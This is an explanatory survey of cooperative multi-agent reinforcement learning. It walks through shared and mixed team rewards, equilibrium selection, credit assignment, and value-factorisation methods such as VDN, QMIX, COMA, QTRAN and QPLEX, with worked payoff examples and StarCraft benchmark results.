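# Training Populations of Agents on Shared Goals in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

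## What it means to train agents on a shared goal

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be opponents, as in chess, or have partly conflicting interests, like drivers at a junction. They may also form a team, in which case the designer rewards every agent for what the group achieves and leaves them to discover how to achieve it. Researchers have trained teams this way in grid worlds, in video games such as StarCraft and Dota 2, and more recently with language models.

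*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), explains much of the field with one small example, level-based foraging. Robots move about a grid and collect apples. Each robot and apple has a level. A group of robots can collect an apple only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the apple's level, so a level-1 robot cannot collect a level-2 apple alone.

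### From one learner to a team

A single learning agent repeats a simple loop. It observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and training adjusts that rule so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximise is

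r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which the field calls the return. A *value function* gives the return that an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its policy. An action-value function, usually written Q, gives the same for a state together with a particular next action. Unlike a program that learns from labelled examples, the agent never sees the right answer. It sees only rewards, and a reward may arrive many moves after the action that earned it.

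With several agents, the model becomes a *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the *joint action*, which is the combination of actions all the agents take at that moment. The game is called "Markov" because earlier history doesn't help predict the next state once the current state and joint action are known. The agents don't have to be allies. They are opponents if their rewards always sum to zero, and they are in a *mixed-motive setting* if their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

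The usual model of a team adds two conditions. Every agent has the same reward function, so that R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ, and no agent sees the whole state, so each acts on its own history of partial observations. This model is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The *team reward* is the single number that every agent receives in full. In a team version of foraging, for example, a robot that sees only the cells around it receives +1 whenever any robot anywhere picks up an apple.

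If all the agents receive the same reward, one central controller could choose everyone's moves, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. A foraging robot has six actions, so a controller of three robots faces 6³ = 216 combinations at every step, and each further robot multiplies the count by six. Search-and-rescue robots may also lose contact with a central controller, so each needs a policy that it can run alone. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 11-by-11 grid with two level-1 robots, a level-1 apple and a level-2 apple. The separate learners, choosing among 6 actions each, learned to solve the task sooner than the central learner, which chose among 36 joint actions. Both approaches ended at the same 13-step plan, in which the robot on the right walks straight to the level-2 apple and waits while the other robot collects the level-1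 apple and then joins it.

### What "unscripted" means

The robots learned that wait through training. The designers wrote the rules of the grid and the rewards but did not program the behaviour, and cooperation is "unscripted" only in this sense. The designers also decided that one apple would need two robots, that each robot could see the other, and that delay would reduce the return. These decisions left few good plans other than the one the robots found.

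Unscripted cooperation does not depend on a team reward either. In that experiment, each robot earned reward only for apples it helped collect. Both earned reward for the level-2 apple, and this was enough to make them cooperate.

Complex teamwork also doesn't require complex thought. Collaborative hunting, in which predators take different and complementary roles, was traditionally seen as a strategy of animals with large brains. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* challenges that view with simulated predators trained with deep reinforcement learning. Their hunts looked highly coordinated, but a fairly simple decision process that responds to the current state was enough to produce them.

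### Shared reward, shared weights, shared training, shared goal

People use the phrase "share a goal" for quite different arrangements of agents. A shared reward means only that every agent receives the same reward, regardless of what it did or what software it runs on.

*Parameter sharing* means that all the agents run on the same neural network and differ only in what they observe or are told. Agents can share parameters without cooperating. For example, a chess program that learns by playing itself can use one network for two players with opposite rewards. Designers like parameter sharing because every agent's experience trains the same network, and the network need not grow with the team. When Albrecht and colleagues tested it on a 6-by-6 foraging grid, it sped up learning but left the final performance about the same. However, if two agents must walk to two different landmarks, a single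 policy that treats them alike cannot represent the best plan, which sends them to opposite places. Giving each agent an index number as an extra input solves this in theory, but in practice one network may not have the capacity for several distinct strategies.

The terms blur easily, and one early comparison called agents "cooperative" even though they had no team reward. Tan (1993), in the conference paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared "independent" and "cooperative" hunters chasing randomly moving prey in a grid world. The cooperative hunters exchanged observations, exchanged records of successful hunts, or used one common policy, which amounts to an early form of shared weights. Hunters with a common policy learned faster than hunters with separate policies but ended up performing no better. Only the hunters that took part in a capture received a reward, and Tan mentioned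 sharing rewards as an idea for future work.

His most instructive task required two hunters to corner a prey together. Independent hunters could not tell whether a partner was near, so each headed for the closest prey, and they failed whenever they chased different ones. Hunters that could sense their partner learned more slowly at first because they had many more situations to learn about, but they later overtook the independent ones. Extra information did not always help. In a simpler task, hunters with a very short range of sight learned worse when they exchanged sightings, because a short-sighted partner could not keep the prey in view for long enough.

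The term *population trained together* describes which agents interact during learning. They may be teammates, rivals, or each at different times. *Population-based training* adds a kind of selection: while the agents learn in parallel, the procedure copies the better ones and varies their settings, sometimes including their rewards. Agents in such a population need experience with one another, but they need not share a reward or a network.

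An *internalised goal* is a property of the finished agent, and it is much harder to establish than the other three. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the policy, but the finished policy can run without any reward. The behaviour of the robot that waits beside the level-2 apple could be explained equally well by a goal of collecting every apple with its partner or by a habit of walking to a certain cell and trying to collect. Every episode of that experiment began from the same layout, so the training results cannot distinguish the two explanations, but moving the apple would. These learners stored a separate value for each state, so nothing they had learned would help them in a new layout, and "habit" is the better description.

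### How much of the reward to share

A designer can also choose a point between individual and team reward. Let rᵢ be the individual reward of agent i, and let the *reward-mixing weight* τ be the share of its training reward that comes from the group average:

rᵢ′ = (1 − τ) rᵢ + τ × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Each agent learns only from its own reward at τ = 0 and only from the group's mean reward at τ = 1. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the group-mean objective as a variant of the fully cooperative setting.

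The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the weight. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With individual rewards, defecting is better against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and against a defector (1 instead of 0). Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mixing changes the payoffs as follows.

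| Own move | Partner's move | Individual reward | Group mean | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5τ |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 5 − 2.5τ |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 > 5 − 2.5τ, which gives τ > 0.8. It is better against a defector when 2.5τ > 1, which gives τ > 0.4. Cooperation is therefore *dominant*, meaning better whatever the partner does, when τ is above 0.8, and defection is dominant when τ is below 0.4.

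Between the two thresholds, each player's best reply is the opposite of its partner's move, so if neither player randomizes, the stable outcomes have one player cooperating and the other defecting. A designer who sets τ to 0.6 and hopes for a bit more than half the benefit could get a pair in which only one agent cooperates. The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If the lone defector got 6 instead of 5, the upper threshold would rise to exactly 1. Social dilemmas played out over many moves, such as the games Cleanup and Harvest, contain the same conflict but have no such simple payoff table.

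Removing conflict between agents can greatly improve their results. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) put several learning agents into a deliberately simple model of climate and economy. Agents that shared a goal reached the model's sustainable future in over 90 per cent of test episodes. Competition between them, for instance through opposing rewards, sharply reduced that success rate.

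Setting τ to 1 makes learning harder because, as Du and colleagues point out, a single team reward does not show which agent's action earned it. Suppose three foraging robots try to collect the same apple, and two of them have levels high enough to lift it without the third. All three receive +1, so training reinforces the third robot's useless attempt along with the other two. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*.

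In a warehouse with 100 robots whose individual rewards fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, averaging the rewards shrinks the benefit of one robot's better choice to a hundredth, but shrinks the random fluctuation only to a tenth. That robot then needs roughly 100 times as many trials to detect the same improvement. Real robots are not independent, so the factor will differ, but in general a higher τ increases agreement between the agents and makes each agent's learning signal noisier.

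### One goal, several ways to reach it

The stag hunt isolates another problem that a team reward does not address. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

With individual rewards, this game has two *Nash equilibria* in which players don't randomize. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing alone. In one, both players hunt stag, and a player who switches to hare lowers their own reward from 4 to 3. In the other, both hunt hare, and a player who switches to stag lowers their own reward from 3 to 0.

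When τ = 1 and the hunters split, one gets 0 and the other gets 3, so each learns from the mean of 1.5. If both are hunting hare and one switches to stag, the mean reward falls from 3 to 1.5, so both-hare is still stable. It is also stable at every lower τ, because a lone stag hunter receives 1.5τ, which never exceeds 1.5. At τ = 1 the hunters have no conflict of interest, but they may still settle for 3 when 4 is available. *Equilibrium selection* is the problem of which stable outcome a group of learners ends up in when there are several.

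Sharing the reward does make the agents more likely to learn to hunt stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag is the better choice when p > (3 − 1.5τ)/4. This threshold is 75 per cent under individual reward (τ = 0) and 37.5 per cent under full sharing (τ = 1). Two learners that start by choosing at random would therefore lean towards hare under individual reward and towards stag under full sharing. But a pair that has already settled on hare and seldom experiments stays there in both cases.

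In other games, agents that each receive the full team reward can fail to learn the best joint action even from a random start. Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied one such game, which they named the climbing game, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Agents A and B each have three actions, and both receive the number in the cell for their pair of actions.

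| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays 2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays 3** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a partner who plays at random, A's three actions earn average rewards of about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Action 1 therefore looks bad, even though the best reward, 11, requires both agents to play it. B is in the same position, so both agents drift to action 3 and a reward of 5. B then discovers that action 2 earns 6 against A's action 3. A responds with action 2, which raises the reward to 7. The pair stays there because reaching 11 requires both agents to switch to action 1 at the same time, and an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward by 37 points.

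Claus and Boutilier tested two kinds of learner in games like this. Independent learners keep one estimate for each of their own actions and move it towards each new reward r by the rule Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is the step size. They treat the partner as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the partner is learning too. Joint-action learners keep an estimate for every combination of the agents' actions, a small *joint value function*, and record how often the partner has taken each action.

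In a game that gave a reward of 10 for matching choices and 0 for a mismatch, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster over 100 trials than independent learners, despite having more information. They knew the value of each combination of moves, but they picked their own moves by averaging those values over the partner's past behaviour, and an independent learner estimates roughly the same average.

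The paper also gives a convergence result for these repeated team games. If the learning steps shrink suitably and exploration fades while every action still gets tried, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches 1, though it may not be the best equilibrium. In another game, with a penalty for certain mismatches, joint-action learners reached a best outcome less often as the penalty grew. Claus and Boutilier found that optimism was a partial remedy. In experiments they called preliminary, agents reached a best outcome every time when they judged each action by its best possible result, weighted by how likely the partner seemed to choose the action needed for that result.

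Newer algorithms have not eliminated the problem. Albrecht and colleagues trained agents on the climbing game with a modern method that uses a central value function during training, and the agents still settled on a reward of 7. In a foraging task with a penalty of 0.6 for a failed solo attempt, robots trained with the same method learned to leave the apples alone. A method called Pareto actor-critic did reach 11, and it eventually solved the foraging task too. It trains each agent on the assumption that its teammates will do their part in the best joint plan. That assumption makes sense only where all agents prefer the same outcome, and working out the teammates' part requires a great deal of computation as the team grows.

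### Credit, coordination and transfer

Agents trained on a shared reward therefore may not be able to tell which of their actions helped, as with the foraging robot that earned +1 for a useless attempt. Some methods, such as VDN and QMIX, address this directly by dividing one team value among the agents, while others leave the team reward whole and rely on large amounts of experience.

Coordination is a separate problem from credit assignment, since agents that assign credit perfectly could still settle on a poor plan, or on a good plan that no other agents use. In the matching game of Claus and Boutilier, independent learners settled on each of the two matching outcomes in about half of the trials, and both outcomes give a reward of 10. But if an agent from a pair that learned one outcome is matched with an agent from a pair that learned the other, the new pair receives 0. *Cross-play*,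 which tests agents with partners from separate training runs, exposes such failures, which do not appear in scores from a single run.

Another question is whether the cooperation transfers to a new partner, a new layout, or a setting without the reward that produced it. Du and colleagues count cooperation with unfamiliar partners among the main challenges of the field. In mixed-motive settings, they also require an agent to withstand partners who try to exploit it while still cooperating with those who reciprocate.

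## Dividing one team value among agents: VDN and QMIX

A joint value function could in principle solve the credit assignment problem, because a designer could use it to compare combinations of actions that differ only in one agent's move. But with n agents and m actions each, every state has mⁿ combinations, or more than 60 million for ten foraging robots. A neural network doesn't have to store each combination separately, but it still has to be accurate across all of them, and the team still has to search them for the best one. Even with few combinations, a robot that sees only its own corner of the grid could not do that search.

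The simple alternative is for each agent to learn independently from the team reward, but that reward also depends on everything its teammates do while they explore and learn.

Value factorisation is a compromise in which the designer trains one value for the whole team but builds it from smaller values, each of which depends on one agent's observations and actions.

### The lazy agent

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) compared a factorised method with both of the simpler approaches. When a single central learner controlled two agents, it learned inefficient policies in which one agent did the work and the other, which they call a *lazy agent*, stayed idle. They attribute this to one agent learning something useful first. The other agent's exploration then gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so training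 discourages the second agent from exploring.

They illustrate this with a two-player football team trained with the number of goals as its shared reward. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. While it shoots badly, standing aside is better for the team, so it isn't free riding on its partner's effort. But this hurts the team later, because the weaker player can't learn to shoot well without shooting.

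Sunehag and colleagues tested pairs of agents in small mazes where each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In Fetch, the agents collect items on the far side of the map and carry them back, and the team scores 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each drop-off. The best plan is a cycle in which one agent reaches the pick-up point as the other gets home. In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends and have to swap sides, on some maps through a corridor so narrow that one must back out to let the other pass. In Checkers, the team gains 10 points when the first agent eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon, but gains or loses only 1 point when the second agent does. Lemons lie between the agents and the apples, so the second agent should clear a path through the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

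### Adding up the values

A value-decomposition network, or VDN, gives each agent its own action-value estimate and takes the sum as the team's value:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is everything that agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. The agents learn their shares from the team reward r. After each step, the training algorithm computes a target, y = r + γ × (the largest Q_tot available at the next step), then adjusts all the agents' networks together to move Q_tot towards y.

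The networks learn to divide the credit because each receives different observations. Suppose that in Fetch, agent 1 is about to drop off an item while agent 2 walks down an empty corridor, and ignore later rewards. If agent 2 learns independently and predicts 0, the reward of 5 produces an error of 5, and agent 2 raises its estimate for walking. Under VDN, agent 1's network can already predict the 5 from what agent 1 sees. Q_tot is then 5 + 0, the error is 0, and agent 2's estimate does not change. Early in training, agent 2 still gets some false credit, but it loses that credit later because it often walks down the corridor when agent 1 isn't dropping off an item.

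The values VDN learned in Fetch showed this division. Each agent's value rose mostly before its own pick-ups and drop-offs, even though the environment always rewarded the team as a whole.

The algorithm needs every agent's history during training, but afterwards each agent needs only its own Qᵢ, an arrangement known as *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Because Q_tot is the sum of the Qᵢ, the agents can find the joint action with the highest Q_tot by each picking the action with its own highest Qᵢ. This also reduces the computation needed for training, because the target requires the best joint action at the next step. For five agents with six actions each, the algorithm can find that joint action by checking 30 individual values instead of 7,776 combinations.

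Sunehag and colleagues ran each design ten times on seven tasks (three Fetch maps, three Switch maps and one Checkers map). The designs with value decomposition clearly outperformed both independent learners and a central learner that chose among joint actions.

However, adding up the values was not enough to prevent the lazy-agent problem on the Fetch map with one corridor when VDN agents had separate networks. Agents that shared their weights and also received an identifier for their role learned that task perfectly. Sharing weights helps because whatever one agent learns is available to the other, but it caused problems in Checkers, where the same apple is worth ten times as much to the team when one particular agent eats it. All seven tasks involved only two agents, and Sunehag and colleagues left larger teams to future work.

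### From a sum to a mixing network

A sum cannot express that one agent's action is worth more when its partner has also done its part. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that decentralised execution doesn't actually require a sum. Each agent can still act alone as long as a rise in its own value never lowers the team's value:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A function with this property is *monotonic*. If agent i switches to an action with a higher Qᵢ, Q_tot rises or stays the same, whatever the others are doing. So if each agent takes the action with its highest Qᵢ, together they choose a best joint action.

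QMIX computes Q_tot with a small neural network, the mixing network, whose inputs are the agents' individual values. A negative weight could make Q_tot fall when an agent's value rises, so QMIX keeps all the weights at zero or above. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce those weights from the full state of the game. How much each agent's value counts can therefore depend on the state in any way, but a rise in that value never lowers Q_tot. The mixing network can't correct an agent's mistakes, though. If two situations look the same to an agent and its ranking of actions is wrong in one of them, Q_tot will be wrong there too.

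Rashid and colleagues showed the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks which of two games the pair will play. In the first, every pair of actions earns 7. In the second, the team earns 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Playing B therefore adds 7 points if the partner also plays B, but only 1 if the partner doesn't. VDN can't represent this because it sums a separate value for each agent, so an agent's B has to add the same amount whatever the partner plays. The sum that best fits the four payoffs values the pair of Bs at 6.5, and VDN learned a value of 6.51. Because this is less than 7, VDN chose the first game and earned 7, while QMIX learned the payoffs almost exactly and earned 8.

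They then tested both methods on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit with limited sight, and the team fought an identical force run by the game's built-in AI at medium difficulty. The team earned reward for damaging the enemy, with bonuses for kills and for winning. On all six maps, independent learners failed to beat the enemy consistently. VDN learned to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time and won most battles between groups of five or eight marines. QMIX performed best overall. Its results were about the same as VDN's on the eight-marine map, and its largest leads were on maps that mixed several unit types. On two of those mixed maps, VDN did worse than a simple rule that makes every unit attack the closest enemy.

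On a map with two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range, agents trained with QMIX learned to block the enemy's Zealots with their own while the Stalkers fired from safety. The reward did not count damage taken, so protecting a Stalker increased the reward only by letting it do more damage later. Rashid and colleagues also removed parts of QMIX to see which mattered. On the mixed-unit maps, a non-linear mixing network without the game state did only as well as VDN or slightly better, and good results required both non-linear mixing and the game state.

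### Comparing with what would have happened

Another way to assign credit is to ask what the team would have earned if one agent had acted differently. Wolpert and Tumer built *difference rewards* on this idea. In the notation of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, agent a receives

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

where s is the state, u is the joint action, u⁻ᵃ is the actions of everyone except a, and cᵃ is a default action such as standing still.

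Suppose the three foraging robots try to lift one apple, and the third is too weak to replace either of the others. If it stood still, the team would still earn 1, so its difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If either of the others stood still, the team would earn nothing, so each of them gets 1 − 0 = 1. These rewards measure how much the team reward depended on each robot. They don't divide the team reward, because they add up to 2 and the team earned 1. An agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

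The method fails to credit agents when they can replace one another. If any two of the three robots could lift the apple, removing one robot would not prevent the lift, so all three would get a difference reward of 0 for a successful lift.

Difference rewards also have practical costs. Computing the subtracted term usually means replaying the moment with a different action, which requires a simulator, and a designer has to choose the default action. COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, avoids both. It trains a central value function, called the *critic*, and uses it only during training. The agents' policies, called *actors*, run without it. COMA compares the value of the joint action with the average value over everything that agent a might have done instead:

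Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over agent a's possible actions u′, and πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) is the probability its policy gives each one after its history τᵃ. The teammates' actions are the same in both terms. Training makes the chosen action more likely if Aᵃ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if a robot that the team needs tries to lift the apple with probability 0.25, its advantage for trying is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The robot that the team doesn't need has an advantage of 0.

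The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and gives one value for each of agent a's own actions, so it needs m outputs instead of mⁿ. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in learning without changing its average direction.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the original StarCraft. The table gives mean win rates in per cent. The two middle columns show the better of two variants on each map. Under the written rule, units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

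| Units on each side | Written rule | Independent learners | Central critic, no counterfactual baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points, and on two maps the central critic alone added much more. On the map with mixed units, COMA still lost to the written rule on average. Rashid and colleagues argue that a fully central critic becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. In their own experiments, Foerster and colleagues found that the bottleneck was instead getting several agents to explore useful combinations of actions.

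### A game that defeats averages

Accurate credit doesn't help agents that abandon the best plan before they have learned to carry it out together. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *QTRAN* with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the payoff table cell for their pair of choices.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
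|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome is 8, which requires both agents to play A. Against a partner who plays at random, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. An agent that learns from these averages therefore moves away from A. Its partner does the same, which lowers A's average further.

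If the partner plays A with probability p, A is the better choice only when 8p − 12(1 − p) > −12p, which gives p > 0.375. A random partner plays A with probability 0.333, slightly below this threshold. Once both agents prefer B and choose at random one time in ten, each agent's partner plays A only one time in 30. The average payoff for A then falls to −11.33, so the agents settle for a payoff of 0.

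This failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*. An agent prefers an action that does tolerably well with many of its partner's actions to one that does best when its partner chooses the right action. The climbing game in the previous section causes the same failure.

COMA's baseline does not prevent it. If both agents choose at random, the average advantage is −0.89 for A and +0.44 for B and C, so training pushes both agents away from A. The credit assignment is correct, because choosing A with a partner who acts at random lowers the team's average reward.

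VDN cannot represent the game. Because VDN adds the agents' values, its estimates for (A, A) and (B, B) must have the same total as those for (A, B) and (B, A), but in this game the totals are 8 and −24. VDN fits the closest sum, and under random play that sum ranks each agent's actions in the same order as the averages do, with A last. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, VDN estimated (A, A) at −5.42, lower than any other pair, and the agents chose a pair worth 0. In a one-step game like this one, VDN's central training does not ease the coordination problem that Claus and Boutilier described, although Sunehag and colleagues had suggested it would.

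QMIX cannot represent the game either. Monotonicity requires agent 1 to rank its actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, but agent 1 does better with A than with B when agent 2 plays A (8 against −12) and better with B when agent 2 plays B (0 against −12). In the experiment, QMIX gave the same value, −8.08, to all five cells in which at least one agent plays A, close to their true average of −8. It learned the other four cells almost exactly, and the agents again earned 0.

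The agents only have to choose A, which doesn't require getting the whole table right. If each agent valued A at 4 and the other actions at 2, both would choose A, although the sum would match only one of the nine payoffs. A monotonic function that values (A, A) at 8 and every other pair at −6 would also lead to the right choice. It fits the table slightly better than the function QMIX learned, with squared errors over the nine cells adding up to 288 instead of about 320. QMIX probably didn't learn this function because A looks worst on average early in training, and later adjustments start from that ranking.

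The same thing happens in longer tasks. Son and colleagues put two or four predators in a grid world and gave the team a reward of +1 when at least two caught a prey together, but a penalty when a predator caught it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1 or 1.5, agents trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

### Remedies and where they stand

QTRAN trains an unrestricted joint value function alongside the agents' individual values, and no longer requires their sum to match that function everywhere. If the agents can see the full state, the sum must equal the joint value at the joint action they would choose, and be at least as large as the joint value everywhere else. If they see only part of the state, QTRAN adds a correction term. Individual values of 4, 2 and 2 meet the full-state condition in the 3×3 game. Values that favour B cannot meet it, because their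 sum would have to be 0 at (B, B) and at least 8 at (A, A), and then the agents would not both favour B.

In the 3×3 game, QTRAN agents chose A. In the grid world with two predators, they cooperated at every penalty tested. With four predators and a penalty of 1.5, the basic version of QTRAN never reached a positive reward, but a version with a stricter condition kept improving.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, object that QTRAN enforces its condition only approximately, so the agents' separate choices may not add up to the best joint action. They make the same objection to *Weighted QMIX* (2020), which gives better joint actions more weight when it fits the team value. QPLEX builds the guarantee into the network. It splits each value into V, the value of the best available action, and an advantage A, which is 0 for the best action and at most 0 for the others. The team value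 is then

Q_tot = V_tot + λ₁A₁ + λ₂A₂ + … + λₙAₙ

The weights λᵢ are always positive, but they can depend on the whole joint action, which makes QPLEX more flexible. In the 3×3 game, V_tot is 8. Let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B or C. The pair (A, B) earns 20 less than the best pair, so agent 2's weight there is 20. The pair (B, B) earns 8 less, so each agent's weight there can be 4. The formula then reproduces every payoff, and each agent still ranks A first. Wang and colleagues report that QPLEX found the best actions in a harder version of the game, in which (B, B) and (C, C) earn 6, and that it clearly outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft II.

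A more flexible function only helps if the agents encounter the good outcome. In the 3×3 experiment, Son and colleagues made both agents choose at random throughout, so they played (A, A) about once in nine steps. Agents that had settled on B and each chose at random one time in ten would play (A, A) about once in 900 steps.

At a conference in 2025, Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a more coordinated way to explore, called EMAX. Each agent trains several value functions from different random starting points and explores by choosing the action with the highest

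(average estimate) + β × (standard deviation of the estimates)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The estimates tend to disagree when an action's result depends on what a partner does, so the bonus draws agents back to actions that might need coordination. In the 3×3 game, the payoffs of A against a random partner vary more than those of B (a standard deviation of 9.4 against 5.7). Both agents would therefore have a reason to keep trying A, which makes it more likely that they try it together.

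EMAX still needs a method of credit assignment. When the team reward is undivided, the disagreement EMAX measures doesn't identify which agents need to coordinate, so Schäfer and colleagues combined EMAX with VDN and QMIX. Across 21 tasks with a common reward, they report that EMAX improved learning efficiency and final results by 47 per cent for VDN and 538 per cent for QMIX. If the second figure applies to final scores, plain QMIX scored less than a sixth of what it scored with EMAX. Many of the tasks had rare rewards, which suit a method designed to explore.

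Agents can also learn optimistically. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea from early methods that reduce the effect of bad results on an agent's estimates to recent optimistic versions of policy-gradient training. An agent that gives little weight to −12 and a lot to 8 will keep trying A. But it can't easily tell an uncooperative partner from bad luck. If a coin toss decided whether A gave 8 or −12, whatever the partner did, the same agent might keep choosing A even though it would lose 2 points on average. According to the paper, designers usually add optimism ad hoc, for example by using different learning rates for good and bad surprises, without a theory of how much is appropriate.

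In 2026, researchers are still working on the problem that the 3×3 game exposes. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the training error as an average over joint actions, weighted by how often the current policy takes them. Under that weighting, once agents prefer B, training does little to correct even a large error at (A, A). VDN and QMIX remain standard reference points. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (October 2026), a paper on teams of language models, still describes both, along with QTRAN and QPLEX. Methods that skip factorisation are also strong competitors to VDN and QMIX.

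Some recent work changes the tasks instead of the learning algorithm. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. It introduces a task generator with a solver that checks whether each layout can be solved and certifies how much cooperation it requires. The paper points out that a weaker test, which keeps any layout with some joint solution, also accepts layouts that one agent could clear alone. On such a layout, a team could get a high score while one of its two agents did nothing.

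## Team reward without credit assignment: PPO in StarCraft

VDN, QMIX and COMA all include methods for working out which agents earned the team's reward. In 2020 and 2021, two groups of researchers skipped this step and gave every agent the whole team reward. Their agents performed as well as or better than those trained with QMIX in most StarCraft battles.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

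*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned battles in StarCraft II into a standard benchmark called SMAC. A StarCraft player normally gathers resources, builds an army and commands all of it, but SMAC includes only the fighting. As in the battles used to test QMIX, a separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

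For each unit in sight, an agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type, according to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024). It also receives its allies' last actions and the terrain around it. It can move, stop or attack a particular enemy, and medical units heal an ally instead of attacking. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, reports that an agent can choose from up to 70 actions because each enemy is a separate target.

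Some maps give both sides the same units, and others give the enemy more. A few require a particular trick, and *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes two examples. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots by retreating while they shoot, which players call kiting. Six Zealots can beat 24 Zerglings by blocking a narrow corridor so that the Zerglings cannot surround them.

### One reward for every agent

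PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is a common method for training single agents. The agent plays a batch of games with its current policy, while a value function predicts the return at each step. An action's advantage, A, is the amount by which the result beat the prediction. As in COMA, training favours actions with a positive advantage, but PPO limits how far one update can go. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

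min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took an action with probability 0.25. If the action turned out well, raising its probability above 0.30 adds nothing more to the objective.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, applied PPO to each unit as if it were alone. In this method, independent PPO, agent i predicts the return from its own observation zᵢ, and its prediction error at each step is

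δᵢ = r + γV(zᵢ′) − V(zᵢ)

where zᵢ′ is the next observation. The advantage is a weighted sum of these errors over the steps that follow. The team reward r is the same for every agent, and the formula never asks what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as COMA does. The agents' advantages differ only because their predictions do, whereas some later language-model teams apply one shared advantage to everyone.

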